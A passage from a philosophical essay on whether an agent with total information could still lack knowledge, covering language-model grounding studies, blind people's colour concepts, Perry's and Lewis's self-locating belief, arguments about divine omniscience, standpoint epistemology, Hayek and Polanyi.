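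Philosophers disagree about whether Ben is possible. Some think an experience is nothing more than its causes, its effects and its relations to other experiences. They would say that if Ben matches Ann in all these respects, red looks the same to both of them. The later Jackson, who thought that seeing red gives us relational information, would presumably agree. Similarity alone probably doesn't determine what red is like, because towns on a map could be arranged in the same pattern as a set of colours, so these philosophers have reason to include causes too. People disagree about whether similarity and causes together are enough, and this is the same question that divides them about Mary.

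### What people born blind know about colour

People blind from birth have never seen a colour, but they have heard others talk about colours all their lives. They are therefore a good test case for how much a person can learn about appearances without seeing them.

*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which Connolly and colleagues asked blind people about fruit and vegetables. Most named the colours accurately. But when asked to sort the fruit and vegetables into groups, they didn't use colour. They seem to have known the colours as one might know the capitals of countries, without thinking of colour as a way a tomato is like a strawberry.

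Kim and colleagues compared how blind and sighted people grouped animals by colour, size, height, shape and texture. Their groupings were broadly similar, with some clear differences. Everyone agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. Blind people can learn the size and shape of a cow by touch, but few people have felt a rhino, so most of what blind people know about its size must come from what others say.

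Sighted people tend to think of red as heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found the same tendency, though weaker, in people who had been blind from an early age. So people can pick up the association without seeing colours, perhaps from the way others talk, but seeing them seems to strengthen it.

Red-green colour blindness affects about 8 per cent of men of European descent. According to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, people with the condition confuse certain colours, such as red with brown and pink with grey, but have grown up with the same traffic lights and talk about colour as everyone else. In naming studies they can often give colours their usual names, so someone who knew only their answers might not guess that they see fewer colours.

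### What language models recover from text

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Early models received no images, so they are a purer test of how much relations and structure alone can tell than blind people, who can touch things and move around. But the models need much more language than people do. A person would take about 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

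The model turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. In a simple model of this kind, described in *What Large Language Models Know* (2024), the words whose numbers are closest to those for "queen" include "princess", "lady", "Elizabeth" and "king". The numbers give each word a position relative to the others, rather like a dot in Newman's drawing.

Text contains a fair amount of information about how colours are related. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites work by Abdou and colleagues (2021) in which language models recovered some of the perceptual structure of colour from text alone.

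The broadest comparison, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), covers about 4,400 English words, such as "flower" and "justice". It compared existing ratings from thousands of people with ratings from four models on 18 scales. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or how concrete a word is, did not ask directly about the senses or the body. Six asked how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, such as smell or touch. Five asked about movements of the hand, foot and other parts of the body.

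Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. On the scales that did not ask about the senses or the body, they found no evidence that the models did worse in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4. Its ratings of how pleasant words are had a correlation of 0.93 with the average human ratings, where 1 means the same order, compared with 0.66 for hand and arm movements. This may be because people don't often describe their movements in writing, or because learning about movement requires a body.

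GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text. Its largest improvements over the text-only GPT-3.5 were on the scales that human ratings link to vision. This suggests that the images helped, but the two models also differed in ways that OpenAI has not disclosed.

The four models date from 2023, and newer ones do better on some of these tasks. Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to rate how strongly each of 751 nouns relates to things like colour, taste, movement and emotion. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with an expected maximum of about 0.89. Larger models generally did better.

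The same models did much worse when they could answer freely. Given 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties of each, they produced too many associated words and too few emotions and inner states. No model had an average correlation above 0.37 with people's answers, against a ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models were not reliably better. The blind people who knew the colours of fruit but did not sort it by colour showed a similar gap between knowing something and using it, though the tasks were very different.

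Extra training can close part of the gap between a model's ratings and people's. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, on people's ratings of words. For English words, the correlation between the distances in the model's ratings and the distances in people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead still raised the English correlation to 0.58, while training on questions and answers about the senses helped much less. The Dutch result shows that the model had learned something more general than a list of English scores, but it learned this from the ratings of people who have bodies.

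### Whether a language model knows anything

Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul propose that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which lets them do tasks, and possibly some of people's knowledge of the world. Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) reject both suggestions in *LLMs don't know anything*. Their view is close to enactivism, which holds that a mind depends on a living creature's activity in its surroundings. They say that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. People use these tools to find their way or to calculate, and Goddu and colleagues think that people use language models in the same way.

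Goddu and colleagues also describe someone who sees coloured light on a wall change from green to yellow to red, and then back to green. She can predict the next colour without knowing that the light comes from a traffic light outside, or what would make the changes stop. They argue that no amount of prediction could give her the idea of making something happen, which children get from acting and watching others act.

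The comparison with a map seems hasty, because a language model can answer questions its builders never had in mind. The traffic-light example is more persuasive, since one can predict a pattern without knowing its cause. But people also write about what happened when they cut the power or changed the bulb, and a model could learn from such reports what would stop the lights. It might still lack whatever a person gains by stopping the lights herself, but that would be a kind of experience, and the model might still know the facts.

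Newman's objection suggests a different worry. If a model has only the relations between words, those relations could fit many things besides the world. But the people who wrote the text perceived colours and coins, and used the words to talk about them. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model relies on this connection with the world "without possessing it". A blind person who says that bananas are yellow also relies on people who have seen them, and we don't usually deny that she knows it. If she differs from the model here, it must be because of the rest of her contact with the world.

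*What Large Language Models Know* goes further and claims that even a model's true sentences are true only by accident, because nothing in its design connects words to things. The ratings make this hard to accept, because a model that agrees closely with people about thousands of words is not getting them right by luck, even if it cannot justify its answers.

Some people sympathetic to enactivism have changed their minds about what it implies. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that either language models can make sense of things without a living body, or it is possible to use language as well as they do without making sense of anything. The second option would weaken the enactivist claim that human thought depends on lived experience, so the paper accepts the first and treats the models as a new kind of sense-maker.

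### Matching answers and experience

A blind person's correct answer that strawberries are red isn't evidence that she has seen red, and the same answer from a language model is no better evidence that the model has. When Xu and colleagues asked models how much they experienced things through the senses, the models replied that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience those things through the senses instead. The scores therefore measure how well the models predict what people say about their own experiences.

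A poor match is weak evidence too. A colour-blind man may disagree with his friends about which socks are brown, but he certainly has experiences of colour. Ben, if he is possible, would agree with Ann about everything and still see different colours. The matches do show that people's talk carries a great deal of information about how colours and other appearances are related, so someone can learn much of it without seeing anything.

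An agent with total information would get a perfect score on all these tests, whether or not it had ever seen a colour. It would know every person's answers and every relation between colours that affects how people sort or compare them.

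## Knowing who, where and when one is

If an agent with total information had taken one of those tests, its answers would be among those it knew, but it might not know which were its own. Philosophers have studied this kind of ignorance mostly through cases in which someone knows many facts and still does the wrong thing.

### The shopper and the hiker

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He pushed his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time round, but he never caught up. Then he realised that he himself was the shopper, and he stopped to straighten the sack in his cart.

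Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped because he came to believe "I am making a mess". An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", which refers to different things depending on who uses it, where and when. Perry argues that the indexical "I" is essential here, because the explanation fails if any other term replaces it. "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry". Similarly, if he had thought that the only bearded philosopher in the Safeway was making a mess, he would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher.

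Even pointing at himself would not be enough. Perry imagines seeing a man with a leaking sack in mirrors at the ends of the counter and not recognising himself. He could point and truly say "He is making a mess", but he would only push his cart faster.

Perry's other examples concern place and time. A man who wrote a hiking guide stands beside Gilmore Lake and wants to leave the wilderness. He knows the best way out from Gilmore Lake is the Mt. Tallac trail, but he does not move, because he can't tell whether he is looking at Gilmore Lake, Clyde Lake or Eagle Lake. A professor knows a meeting starts at noon, but when noon comes he stays sitting in his office until he realises that the meeting is starting now.

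Perry suggests giving the lost author a true-or-false exam. He would mark "Mt. Tallac is higher than either of the Maggie Peaks" the same way whether he was lost or not. His answer would change only for a sentence such as "That is Gilmore Lake in front of me". An agent with total information would mark every sentence without an indexical correctly, but it could still be lost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs*, the usual term "self-location" is helpful but misleading in at least one respect, since Perry knew which aisle he was in.

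### Lewis's two gods

The hiker still has facts to learn about the lakes, but Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes two gods who have no more facts to learn. They know exactly which possible world they inhabit, so they know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that this may be because they see every part of their world equally well, so neither can tell where he is looking from.

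A centred world is a possible world together with a marked individual and time in it. Call the gods' world W, and let U be a world just like it except that the god on the tallest mountain throws down stones. If we leave time aside, each world has two centres, one for each god.

| World | Centre | "Manna falls from the tallest mountain" | "I live on the tallest mountain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | god on the tallest mountain | true | true |
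| W | god on the coldest mountain | true | false |
| U | god on the tallest mountain | false | true |
| U | god on the coldest mountain | false | false |

The sentence about manna has the same truth value at both centres of a world, so it expresses a proposition in Lewis's sense, a set of possible worlds. "I live on the tallest mountain" is true at one centre and false at the other. The gods know about the manna, so they can cross out both rows for U, and total information lets them cross out every world except W. The two rows for W remain, and no proposition could remove one without removing the other.

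Lewis concluded that we should describe believing something as ascribing a property to oneself. A god who found out which god he was might ascribe to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain. Someone who believes an ordinary proposition ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where it is true, so the proposal covers both kinds of belief.

Some philosophers would say that the gods are missing a proposition. Call the god on the tallest mountain Alf and the other Bert, and suppose there is a world V that is just like W except that Alf and Bert have traded places. Perhaps Alf does not know whether he lives in W or V. Lewis grants that there is such a world, and then supposes that Alf knows he isn't in it. Alf now knows that Alf lives on the tallest mountain, but he still doesn't know whether he is Alf.

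This makes a difference to what a god should do. Suppose that a storm will hit the tallest mountain tonight and miss the coldest, and that the gods know everything except what they are about to do. A god caught outside in the storm loses 10 units of value, and sheltering in a cave costs 1. If a god thinks he is equally likely to be on either mountain, staying outside has an expected cost of

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

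so he should shelter. Both gods reason in this way, and the one on the coldest mountain spends the night in a cave for nothing. If they knew which was which, only Alf would shelter. The gods need not be selfish for this to matter. Even if both of them cared only about keeping Alf safe, each would have to know whether his own going into a cave would do it.

Lewis's discussion of another of Perry's characters suggests that the gods could work out where they are without narrowing their view, although seeing from only one mountain would give them a clue. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. He cannot work out who or where he is from the books alone, but he can also see what is around him. If he reads that exactly one person in the world has shelves like these in front of him, and that this person is Lingens,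 in aisle five on floor six, he can conclude that he is Lingens and that he is there. In the same way, a god who felt a bitter wind could consult his complete knowledge of both mountains and conclude that he was Bert. He would need a sensation of his own to start from, but he would not have to forget anything about the other mountain.

Lewis extends the point to time. An insomniac may know that he lies awake all through the night of 13–14 February 1978, wondering what time it is. At 3:49 he could know everything about that night, including what he is like at 3:49, without knowing that it is 3:49 now.

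### The argument against omniscience

Norman Kretzmann argued in 1966 that knowledge of this kind is a problem for an omniscient God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two arguments in his paper. One is that a being who always knows what time it is must know different things at different times, so an omniscient God could not be unchanging, though traditional theists believe God is. Franz Brentano had already made this point, observing that God knows today that Brentano is writing, but yesterday knew only that he was going to write. Kretzmann's other argument concerns Jones, the amnesiac in the hospital. When Jones realises that he himself is in the hospital, he knows something that, according to Kretzmann, nobody but Jones can know, so an omniscient God would have to be Jones.

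Grim turned the argument about Jones into a general case against omniscience in 1985, using Perry's shopper as his example. Torre (2006), in *De Se Knowledge and the Possibility of an Omniscient Being*, sets out the steps, which come to this:

1. When the shopper realises that he is making a mess, he comes to know something.
2. Nobody else can know what he then knows.
3. The shopper is not omniscient.
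4. An omniscient being would know everything that anyone knows.
5. So there is no omniscient being.

Step 3 is safe. Denying step 4 would allow a being to count as omniscient even though a man in a supermarket knew something it didn't. Omnisubjectivity, a complete grasp of every conscious being's first-person perspective, would not obviously help, because a being could grasp how everything seems to the shopper without being the one making the mess. Most replies therefore try to show that someone else can know what the shopper knows.

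One such reply comes from Perry's own theory, which distinguishes what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. All the shoppers who thought "I am making a mess" were in the same state, so they all looked in their carts, but each had a belief about a different person. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state. On this view, God could know exactly what Perry knows, but in another way. Buckareff (2012), in *Omniscience, the Incarnation, and Knowledge De Se*, gives the example of two friends who both know that snow is white, one through an English sentence and the other through a German one.

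Grim (2000) answers in *The Being That Knew Too Much* that a man who recognises himself in the mirror has clearly learned something, and that he is then ashamed of the very thing he has learned. Perry could say that people often talk of learning something when they find a new way to think about an old fact, as when a woman discovers that the man on her bus is the mayor. That would protect the claim that God knows every fact, but God would still lack whatever makes shoppers stop and look in their carts.

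Jonathan Kvanvig gives a similar reply about time. On his view, "Today is 1 June 1984", said on that date, expresses the same proposition as "Yesterday was 1 June 1984", said the day after. People grasp it directly on that day and indirectly at other times. An unchanging God could grasp every moment indirectly. But as Craig points out in *Omniscience, Tensed Facts, and Divine Eternity*, this makes the proposition itself tenseless. A God who grasped no moment directly would know when every meeting starts, but it is hard to see how he could know that one was starting now.

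Edward Wierenga proposed instead that the shopper believes a proposition involving his individual essence, a property that he could not lack and nobody else could have. God can believe this proposition without having a belief about himself, because the essence is the shopper's. Roderick Chisholm, whose theory Wierenga adapted, had held that nobody can grasp propositions involving another person's essence. Wierenga dropped this claim because it would have established the second step of Grim's argument.

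Torre finds two faults with Wierenga's version. He imagines realising at a party that his hair is on fire, and jumping into the pool. If another guest, Susan, can know the same proposition and stay where she is, the proposition does not explain why he jumped. He also applies the proposal to Lewis's two gods, who both know the proposition that combines Alf's essence with living on the tallest mountain. Wierenga's account implies that Alf therefore knows that he himself lives there, but he doesn't, because he doesn't know that the essence is his.

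Torre's own solution uses Lewis's theory of properties. In one sense, Susan knows what Torre knows if her hair is on fire too and she realises it. In another sense, a guest called Sam knows what Torre knows if he sees that Torre's hair is on fire. Nobody except Torre can know it in both ways at once, so Torre thinks that omniscience requires only Sam's kind of knowledge. Grim's objection that God cannot truly ascribe mess-making to himself concerns only Susan's kind. Torre's solution seems to work against Grim, but it sets a low standard for omniscience. Lewis's gods could presumably have Sam's kind of knowledge about every inhabitant of their world and still not know which mountain they were on.

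Yujin Nagasawa accepts that God cannot know what the shopper knows. According to Buckareff, Nagasawa treats omniscience as a set of powers to know things, which form part of God's omnipotence. On the usual view, an omnipotent being need not be able to do what is necessarily impossible. God could have the shopper's knowledge only by being the shopper, and one person cannot be another. God therefore lacks no power that an omnipotent being should have.

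This excuses God for lacking the knowledge but does not show that there is nothing to know. Grim's complaint that a weak enough definition would make a stone omniscient has less force here, because Nagasawa's excuse covers only things that no other being could know. Buckareff raises a further problem for Christians. If God became incarnate as Jesus, God could know "I am hungry" through a human mind. But Christians traditionally hold that God did not have to become incarnate, so God would have this power in some possible worlds and not in others, and would not be omniscient by necessity. One could require only that God have the greatest power to know available in each world, but Buckareff thinks this would make omniscience too easy to achieve.

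Wierenga later suggested changing the definition of omniscience. Let a perspective ⟨x, t⟩ be a person x at a time t, and let "I am making a mess" be a proposition that can be true at one perspective and false at another. The new definition, which the Stanford entry labels D4, makes S omniscient if and only if two conditions hold for every proposition p and every perspective ⟨x, t⟩:

(i) whenever p is true at ⟨x, t⟩, S knows that it is true there;

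(ii) if ⟨x, t⟩ is S's own perspective and p is true there, S also knows p itself at that perspective.

God has to know that "I am making a mess" is true at ⟨Perry, noon⟩. Only Perry, if he were omniscient, would have to know it in the way that would make him stop his cart. The definition also sensibly implies that Lewis's gods are not omniscient. They know what is true at each perspective, which gives them the total information that (i) requires, but they lack the self-locating knowledge that (ii) requires.

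Grim could still reply that the shopper knows something that no omniscient being knows, and that Wierenga has merely stopped requiring omniscient beings to know it. The definition also relies on the idea of knowing something at a perspective, which Perry had found hard to define. Perry's professor might write "My meeting starts now" on the board and believe for hours that this is true for him at noon. When noon comes, he believes that it is true at what is in fact his own perspective, yet he may still sit in his chair. Condition (ii) must require more than that, but Wierenga's definition doesn't say what.

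### Doubts about self-location

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, and separately Ofra Magidor, deny that these cases reveal a special kind of knowledge. They treat Perry's shopper as another example of Gottlob Frege's puzzle, in which someone thinks of one thing in two ways without realising that it is one thing. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. If she needs rescuing, she will run up to the roof if she hears that Superman is there, but not if she hears that Clark Kent is. Nobody concludes from this that there is a special kind of knowledge about Superman, and they see no more reason to conclude that the shopper lacks a special kind of knowledge about himself.

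The sceptics are right that much of Perry's argument would work with other words. "Clark Kent is on the roof" would explain why Lois ran upstairs only if she also believed that Clark Kent was Superman, just as "John Perry is making a mess" must be combined with "I am John Perry". The word "I" is not sufficient either. *The Essential Non-Indexical* introduces a third god, who is omniscient and can think about herself as "I", but cannot think of herself as identical to anything she knows about in another way. She would presumably be as lost as Alf and Bert, because she lacks a connection between "I" and the rest of her knowledge.

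Lewis's gods, Alf and Bert, are harder for the sceptics to explain than Lois because they already have total information. Lois would no longer be confused if she had it, because she would know that the man in the cape is the reporter. A sceptic can answer that "I" is one more way of thinking about Alf, and that a description for general use leaves it out. But it is an unusual one, because only Alf can use it to think about Alf.

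In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock (2006) argue that any general-purpose thinking agent needs a way to refer to itself that does not depend on a description. For example, a warehouse robot that learned that robot 12's battery was low would not know whether to go to the charger if it could not tell that it was robot 12. Cappelen and Dever hold, however, that an agent can act without first-person thoughts. The robot's builders might connect the message directly to robot 12's wheels, so that it reached the charger without thinking of itself. That seems possible for a fixed list of messages and actions, but it is harder to imagine for an agent that must work out what to do in situations its builders did not foresee.

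In *Against Self-Location* (2024), Emily Adlam accepts that people can be uncertain about which person they are, but denies that rationality requires them to assign particular probabilities to the possibilities. If she wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is, she calls her uncertainty superficially self-locating. She woke at only one time in each possible world, and her probabilities can reflect how long people usually sleep. She calls the uncertainty pure in a case devised by Adam Elga, in which a man who believes he is Dr Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate with exactly the same experiences. Both men exist in the same world, and no physical process placed him in one body rather than the other, so his probabilities have no such process to reflect. Adlam thinks that any consistent set of probabilities is as rational as any other in such a case.

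An agent with total information has ruled out every world except its own, so any uncertainty it has left is purely about who, where or when it is. Laplace thought that the all-knowing intelligence he imagined would have no use for probability. But the gods Alf and Bert can use it to decide whether to shelter from the storm. Each should shelter if 10p > 1, where p is the probability that he is on the tallest mountain. A god who set p at 1/20 would stay outside, and on Adlam's view he would have made no mistake in reasoning.

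Many people would say that each god should assign a probability of 1/2 to being either one, since neither has any evidence about which he is. Nick Bostrom defends a similar way of assigning probabilities by imagining prisoners who must bet on which kind of cell they are in. If they all follow his advice, 90 per cent of them win. Adlam replies that betting arguments depend on a goal, such as maximising the number of prisoners who win, and that someone with a different goal could reasonably use different probabilities. If she is right, there is no single answer to how much Alf should pay to find out who he is, though he would still shelter for certain if he knew.

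### What a complete description needs

In *Constructing the World*, David Chalmers (2012) asks whether someone could work out every truth from a limited stock of basic ones. The stock he considers, called PQTI, has four parts, which he defines in his *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*. P contains the physical truths, and Q contains the truths about conscious experience. I contains indexical truths, which use "I", "now" or a "this" that picks out a present experience. T is a "that's all" clause, like a line at the end of a list of the people in a room saying that nobody else is there. Without that line, the list would not rule out someone who was left off it.

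Chalmers also imagines a virtual-reality device, the cosmoscope, that would convey the information in P, Q and I. If the device left out I, its user could visit every room in the world and look into every mind without finding out which mind was hers.

Total information includes P, T and whatever in Q can be stated without a point of view. By definition it leaves out I, which is a small omission, since Alf would need little more than "I am the god on the tallest mountain" and "It is now noon". Leaving out I also takes nothing away from P, T or Q. Lewis says that impersonal knowledge and the rest "fit together as nicely as you please". He compares impersonal knowledge to a map without a dot to mark where it is, like the visitor's map of the city. Unlike leaving off the railways, leaving off the dot does not give a false picture of the countryside.

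Beliefs about what time it is now must be constantly updated. Perry's professor should believe first that the meeting will begin, then that it is beginning, and then that it has begun. He believes throughout that it starts at noon, so he loses no facts about the meeting. Perry mentions Rip Van Winkle, who slept for twenty years and woke up in the same belief states as before. Because the time had changed, those states now gave him a new set of mostly false beliefs, such as that he was a young man. An agent that knew what happened in every year of history could make the same mistake if it lost track of the date.

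## Knowledge that comes with a social position or a particular place

A clock or a dot on the map would be enough to help an agent that had lost its place. Many feminist philosophers think that position affects knowledge in more ways than by telling people where or when they are. A nurse and a hospital manager may know different things about the same ward because they do different work and different people confide in them. Telling the manager where she is standing would not give her the nurse's knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, feminist epistemology studies how gender does and should influence our ideas of knowledge and knowers.

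### The god trick

The historian of science Donna Haraway thought that nobody could have a view from nowhere, and in *Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988) she called the pretence of having one "the god trick". She began with how seeing works. A dog has few retinal cells for colour but devotes a large part of its brain to smell, so it perceives a street differently from its owner. Instruments are selective too. A book for the National Geographic Society's centenary presented colour pictures of the outer planets as if readers were seeing the planets directly, but people had made the pictures from a spacecraft's digital signals and enhanced the colours.

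Haraway concluded that "only partial perspective promises objective vision" because she thought people should be answerable for what they claim to know. Suppose a town planner reports that a street is quiet. If he adds that he listened from the town hall steps on a Tuesday morning, a resident can tell him to come back on Saturday night. If he presents the finding as simply how things are, she has less basis for challenging it. Haraway thought relativism had the same fault, since someone who treats every view of the street as equally good does not have to answer the resident either.

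This is good advice for planners, but an agent with total information would not be pretending to know everything. It would know how the street sounds at every hour, and what the spacecraft's instruments missed. Haraway said that objectivity is impossible from the position of "the One God", but by objectivity she meant taking a position and answering to others for it. A being that knew every fact could still fail to do that.

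Griffioen's *Nowhere Men and Divine I's* (2021) connects the god trick with the God of traditional theology, who has no body, is outside time and cannot be affected by anything. She thinks philosophers have often modelled the ideal reasoner on this God, and she criticises that ideal in two ways. First, people who claim to be neutral often mistake the outlook of their own powerful group for neutrality. Second, neutrality and detachment may not always be the best standards, because anger, for example, can sometimes help people understand a situation. Only the second criticism could apply to an agent with total information, since that agent would not mistake one group's outlook for the truth.

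Haraway, whose subtitle refers to "the privilege of partial perspective", valued partial views for the connections that people can make between them. She did not recommend knowing less. *Feminist Epistemologies*, a textbook chapter from Rebus Community, similarly holds that the most complete knowledge comes from dialogue between people with different standpoints. Haraway was more suspicious of completeness, and distrusted attempts to add all the partial views together. She also objected to making one group's language the standard that everyone else had to translate into. Total information avoids this objection, at least by definition, because it includes truths stated in anybody's vocabulary.

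### Standpoint theory

Haraway was partly responding to standpoint theory, which feminists developed from Marx's idea that workers can see things about capitalism that owners tend to miss. It combines three claims:

1. What people are in a position to know depends partly on their social position.
2. People in some disadvantaged positions tend to know more than others about how that disadvantage works.
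3. A standpoint is something people achieve by thinking critically together about their position, and they do not inherit it with the position.

Suppose Rosa cooks and cleans for the Hale family and then goes home to her own children. She knows what the Hales throw away, how they talk about her when guests come, and how much work it takes to keep their house looking as if nobody works there. She also knows what her children miss when she stays late. Mrs Hale has never seen Rosa's kitchen. In 1986 the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins called Black American women in this position "outsiders within".

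Rosa also has a stronger reason to pay attention, because she might lose her job if she misjudges Mrs Hale's mood, whereas Mrs Hale risks much less by misjudging Rosa's. Griffioen makes this point about people on the margins of an academic discipline, who often have to be able to see things as the dominant group does to survive there. But Rosa's advantage is limited to certain subjects, and Mrs Hale presumably knows more about others, such as the family's investments.

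Standpoint theorists generally deny that Rosa's position gives her this understanding automatically. If it did, they could not explain why some people accept the ideas used to justify mistreating them. Rosa might believe that Mrs Hale simply forgets to pay her for the extra hours. Then she talks to other domestic workers on the bus and finds that their employers also ask them to stay late without pay "as a favour". Together they realise that the practice is common, and perhaps they give it a name. In the 1970s, American women began to use the term "sexual harassment" after comparing their experiences at work.

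The philosopher Briana Toole puts this kind of consciousness-raising at the centre of her version of standpoint theory. On this view, having been badly treated is not enough to give someone the knowledge, and it may not be necessary. Mrs Hale's daughter could go to the workers' meetings, learn to recognise the practice and come to know what the workers know about it.

Sandra Harding argued that scientists should examine their own assumptions as closely as their evidence, and begin their research from the lives of people outside the dominant group. She called this strong objectivity. Researchers who check one another's work can catch mistakes on which they disagree, but they are likely to miss assumptions they all share. Suppose some economists, all of whom employ cleaners, measure housework by asking families how many hours they spend on it. Their survey will miss the hours Rosa spends cleaning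 the Hales' house. They would have noticed those hours if they had begun with Rosa's day.

An agent with total information does not need to do any of this. It knows how many hours Rosa worked and how many Mrs Hale paid for, and the same about every other household. It does not need strong objectivity, which is a method for finding mistakes. It also would not miss a truth that the workers had to invent a word to state, unless the word expressed a concept of the kind Loar describes, which people can grasp only by having an experience.

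### Where the advantage comes from

Lidal Dror argues that oppressed people's advantage in knowledge is contingent. They tend to have more of the relevant experiences and more motivation to understand them, but someone else could have these too. Dror rejects the stronger view that only people who live under oppression can have some of the knowledge, except in some cases where what an experience feels like matters to what the person knows.

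We can state the difference using probability. Let K be the claim that a certain person knows how employers avoid paying for extra hours, let E describe her relevant experiences and motives, and let S be her social position. If the advantage is contingent in the way Dror describes, then

P(K | E, S) = P(K | E)

Once we know what someone has seen and how much she cares about it, learning that she is a domestic worker should not change our estimate of how likely she is to know. If we don't know those things, her social position is still a useful clue. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, which discusses Dror's work, similarly suggests that social position could stand in for sources of advantage we cannot observe. ("Zetetic" means concerned with inquiry.) The paper defends seeking out evidence from oppressed people and leaves open whether there are also moral reasons to defer to them more fully.

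A government inquiry into domestic work would therefore be wise to hear from workers like Rosa first. An agent with total information would not need S as a clue, because it would already know K. Most of what Rosa knows consists of ordinary facts that Mrs Hale could learn if she tried, and Dror seems right about these. A harder case is what it is like for Rosa to hear the guests discuss her as if she weren't there. But the same difficulty arises with what Mary learns when she sees red, and it would arise with the guests' experiences too.

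### Perspectives in science

Some philosophers of science also hold that knowledge always comes from a perspective. In *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), Ronald Giere compared scientific instruments to colour vision. An infrared telescope and an X-ray telescope produce different, incomplete pictures of the same galaxy. Giere thought that theories were similar, and that a physicist should claim only that, according to a well-confirmed theory, the world is roughly a certain way.

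Michela Massimi's *Perspectival Realism* (2022) examines how scientists use models that seem to conflict. Physicists have treated the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, which helps to explain how it can split, and as a set of particles moving in separate shells, which helps to explain why nuclei with certain numbers of particles are unusually stable. A nucleus can hardly be both literally. Massimi thinks that such models help scientists explore what is possible, and that communities in different times and places can use them to gain knowledge of real phenomena.

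These views, like standpoint theory, hold that people can learn about a real world from a particular position. Miranda Fricker has also used the term "perspectival realism", which Griffioen explains as the view that there are many perspectives on a shared world and that more than one can be rational. One difference from standpoint theory is that an astronomer can switch from infrared to X-ray pictures in an afternoon, while Rosa cannot trade positions with Mrs Hale. Giere also does not claim that less powerful people have better perspectives. Massimi is closer to standpoint theory, because she discusses how accounts of science have left out the contributions of less powerful communities.

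An agent with total information would have both pictures of the galaxy and would know what each model of the nucleus gets right. Giere might object that claims are true only according to some theory. Even so, the agent could know what is true according to each theory, and if Giere is right, there may be no further description of the nucleus for it to know.

### Hayek on local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek defended local knowledge for reasons unrelated to oppression. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues that central planners cannot make good use of "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail empty or half-empty. By the time a planning office heard about the space, the ship might have left. The office would also work from statistics, which group together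 ships that differ in ways that matter to the shipper.

Hayek thought that prices let people act on local knowledge without anyone having to collect it in one place. Suppose a mine closes and tin becomes scarce. The price rises, and a manufacturer who uses tin looks for a substitute without needing to know about the mine. She benefits from not having to find out why tin is scarce, but this doesn't mean that her ignorance itself benefits her.

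The fact that a ship is leaving half-empty on Tuesday is easy to state, but planners would have to keep track of millions of such facts as they change. Hayek began his article by saying that if we had all the relevant information about what people want and what resources exist, only a problem of logic would remain. His argument is therefore explicitly about planners who lack total information.

### Knowing more than we can tell

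Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others, but we usually can't say how we do it. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge.

His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, so that she rides along a curve that brings her upright again. If she is leaning at an angle θ and travelling at speed v, the curve she needs is roughly

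curvature = g tan θ / v²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the same lean calls for a quarter of the curvature. Polanyi pointed out that cyclists don't know this rule, and that learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

An agent with total information knows the rule for balancing a bicycle, and also which way to turn the handlebars at every moment of every ride. It might still fall off, just as it might be unable to swim or, if Lewis was right, to imagine red. Polanyi also observed that a pianist who starts paying attention to her fingers may get confused and have to stop. To recover, she only needs to turn her attention back to the music, and she can still know what her fingers are doing.

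The sociologist Harry Collins has divided tacit knowledge into several kinds, and Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, use two of them to compare language models with scientists. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't yet. For example, early builders of a type of carbon dioxide laser often worked from circuit diagrams. They put a heavy component, a capacitor about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser did not work. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its design and hung the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode. Their lasers worked because this kept the connecting wire short, although some of the builders may not have known that. Scientists wrote the explanation down later, but an agent with total information would have had it from the start.

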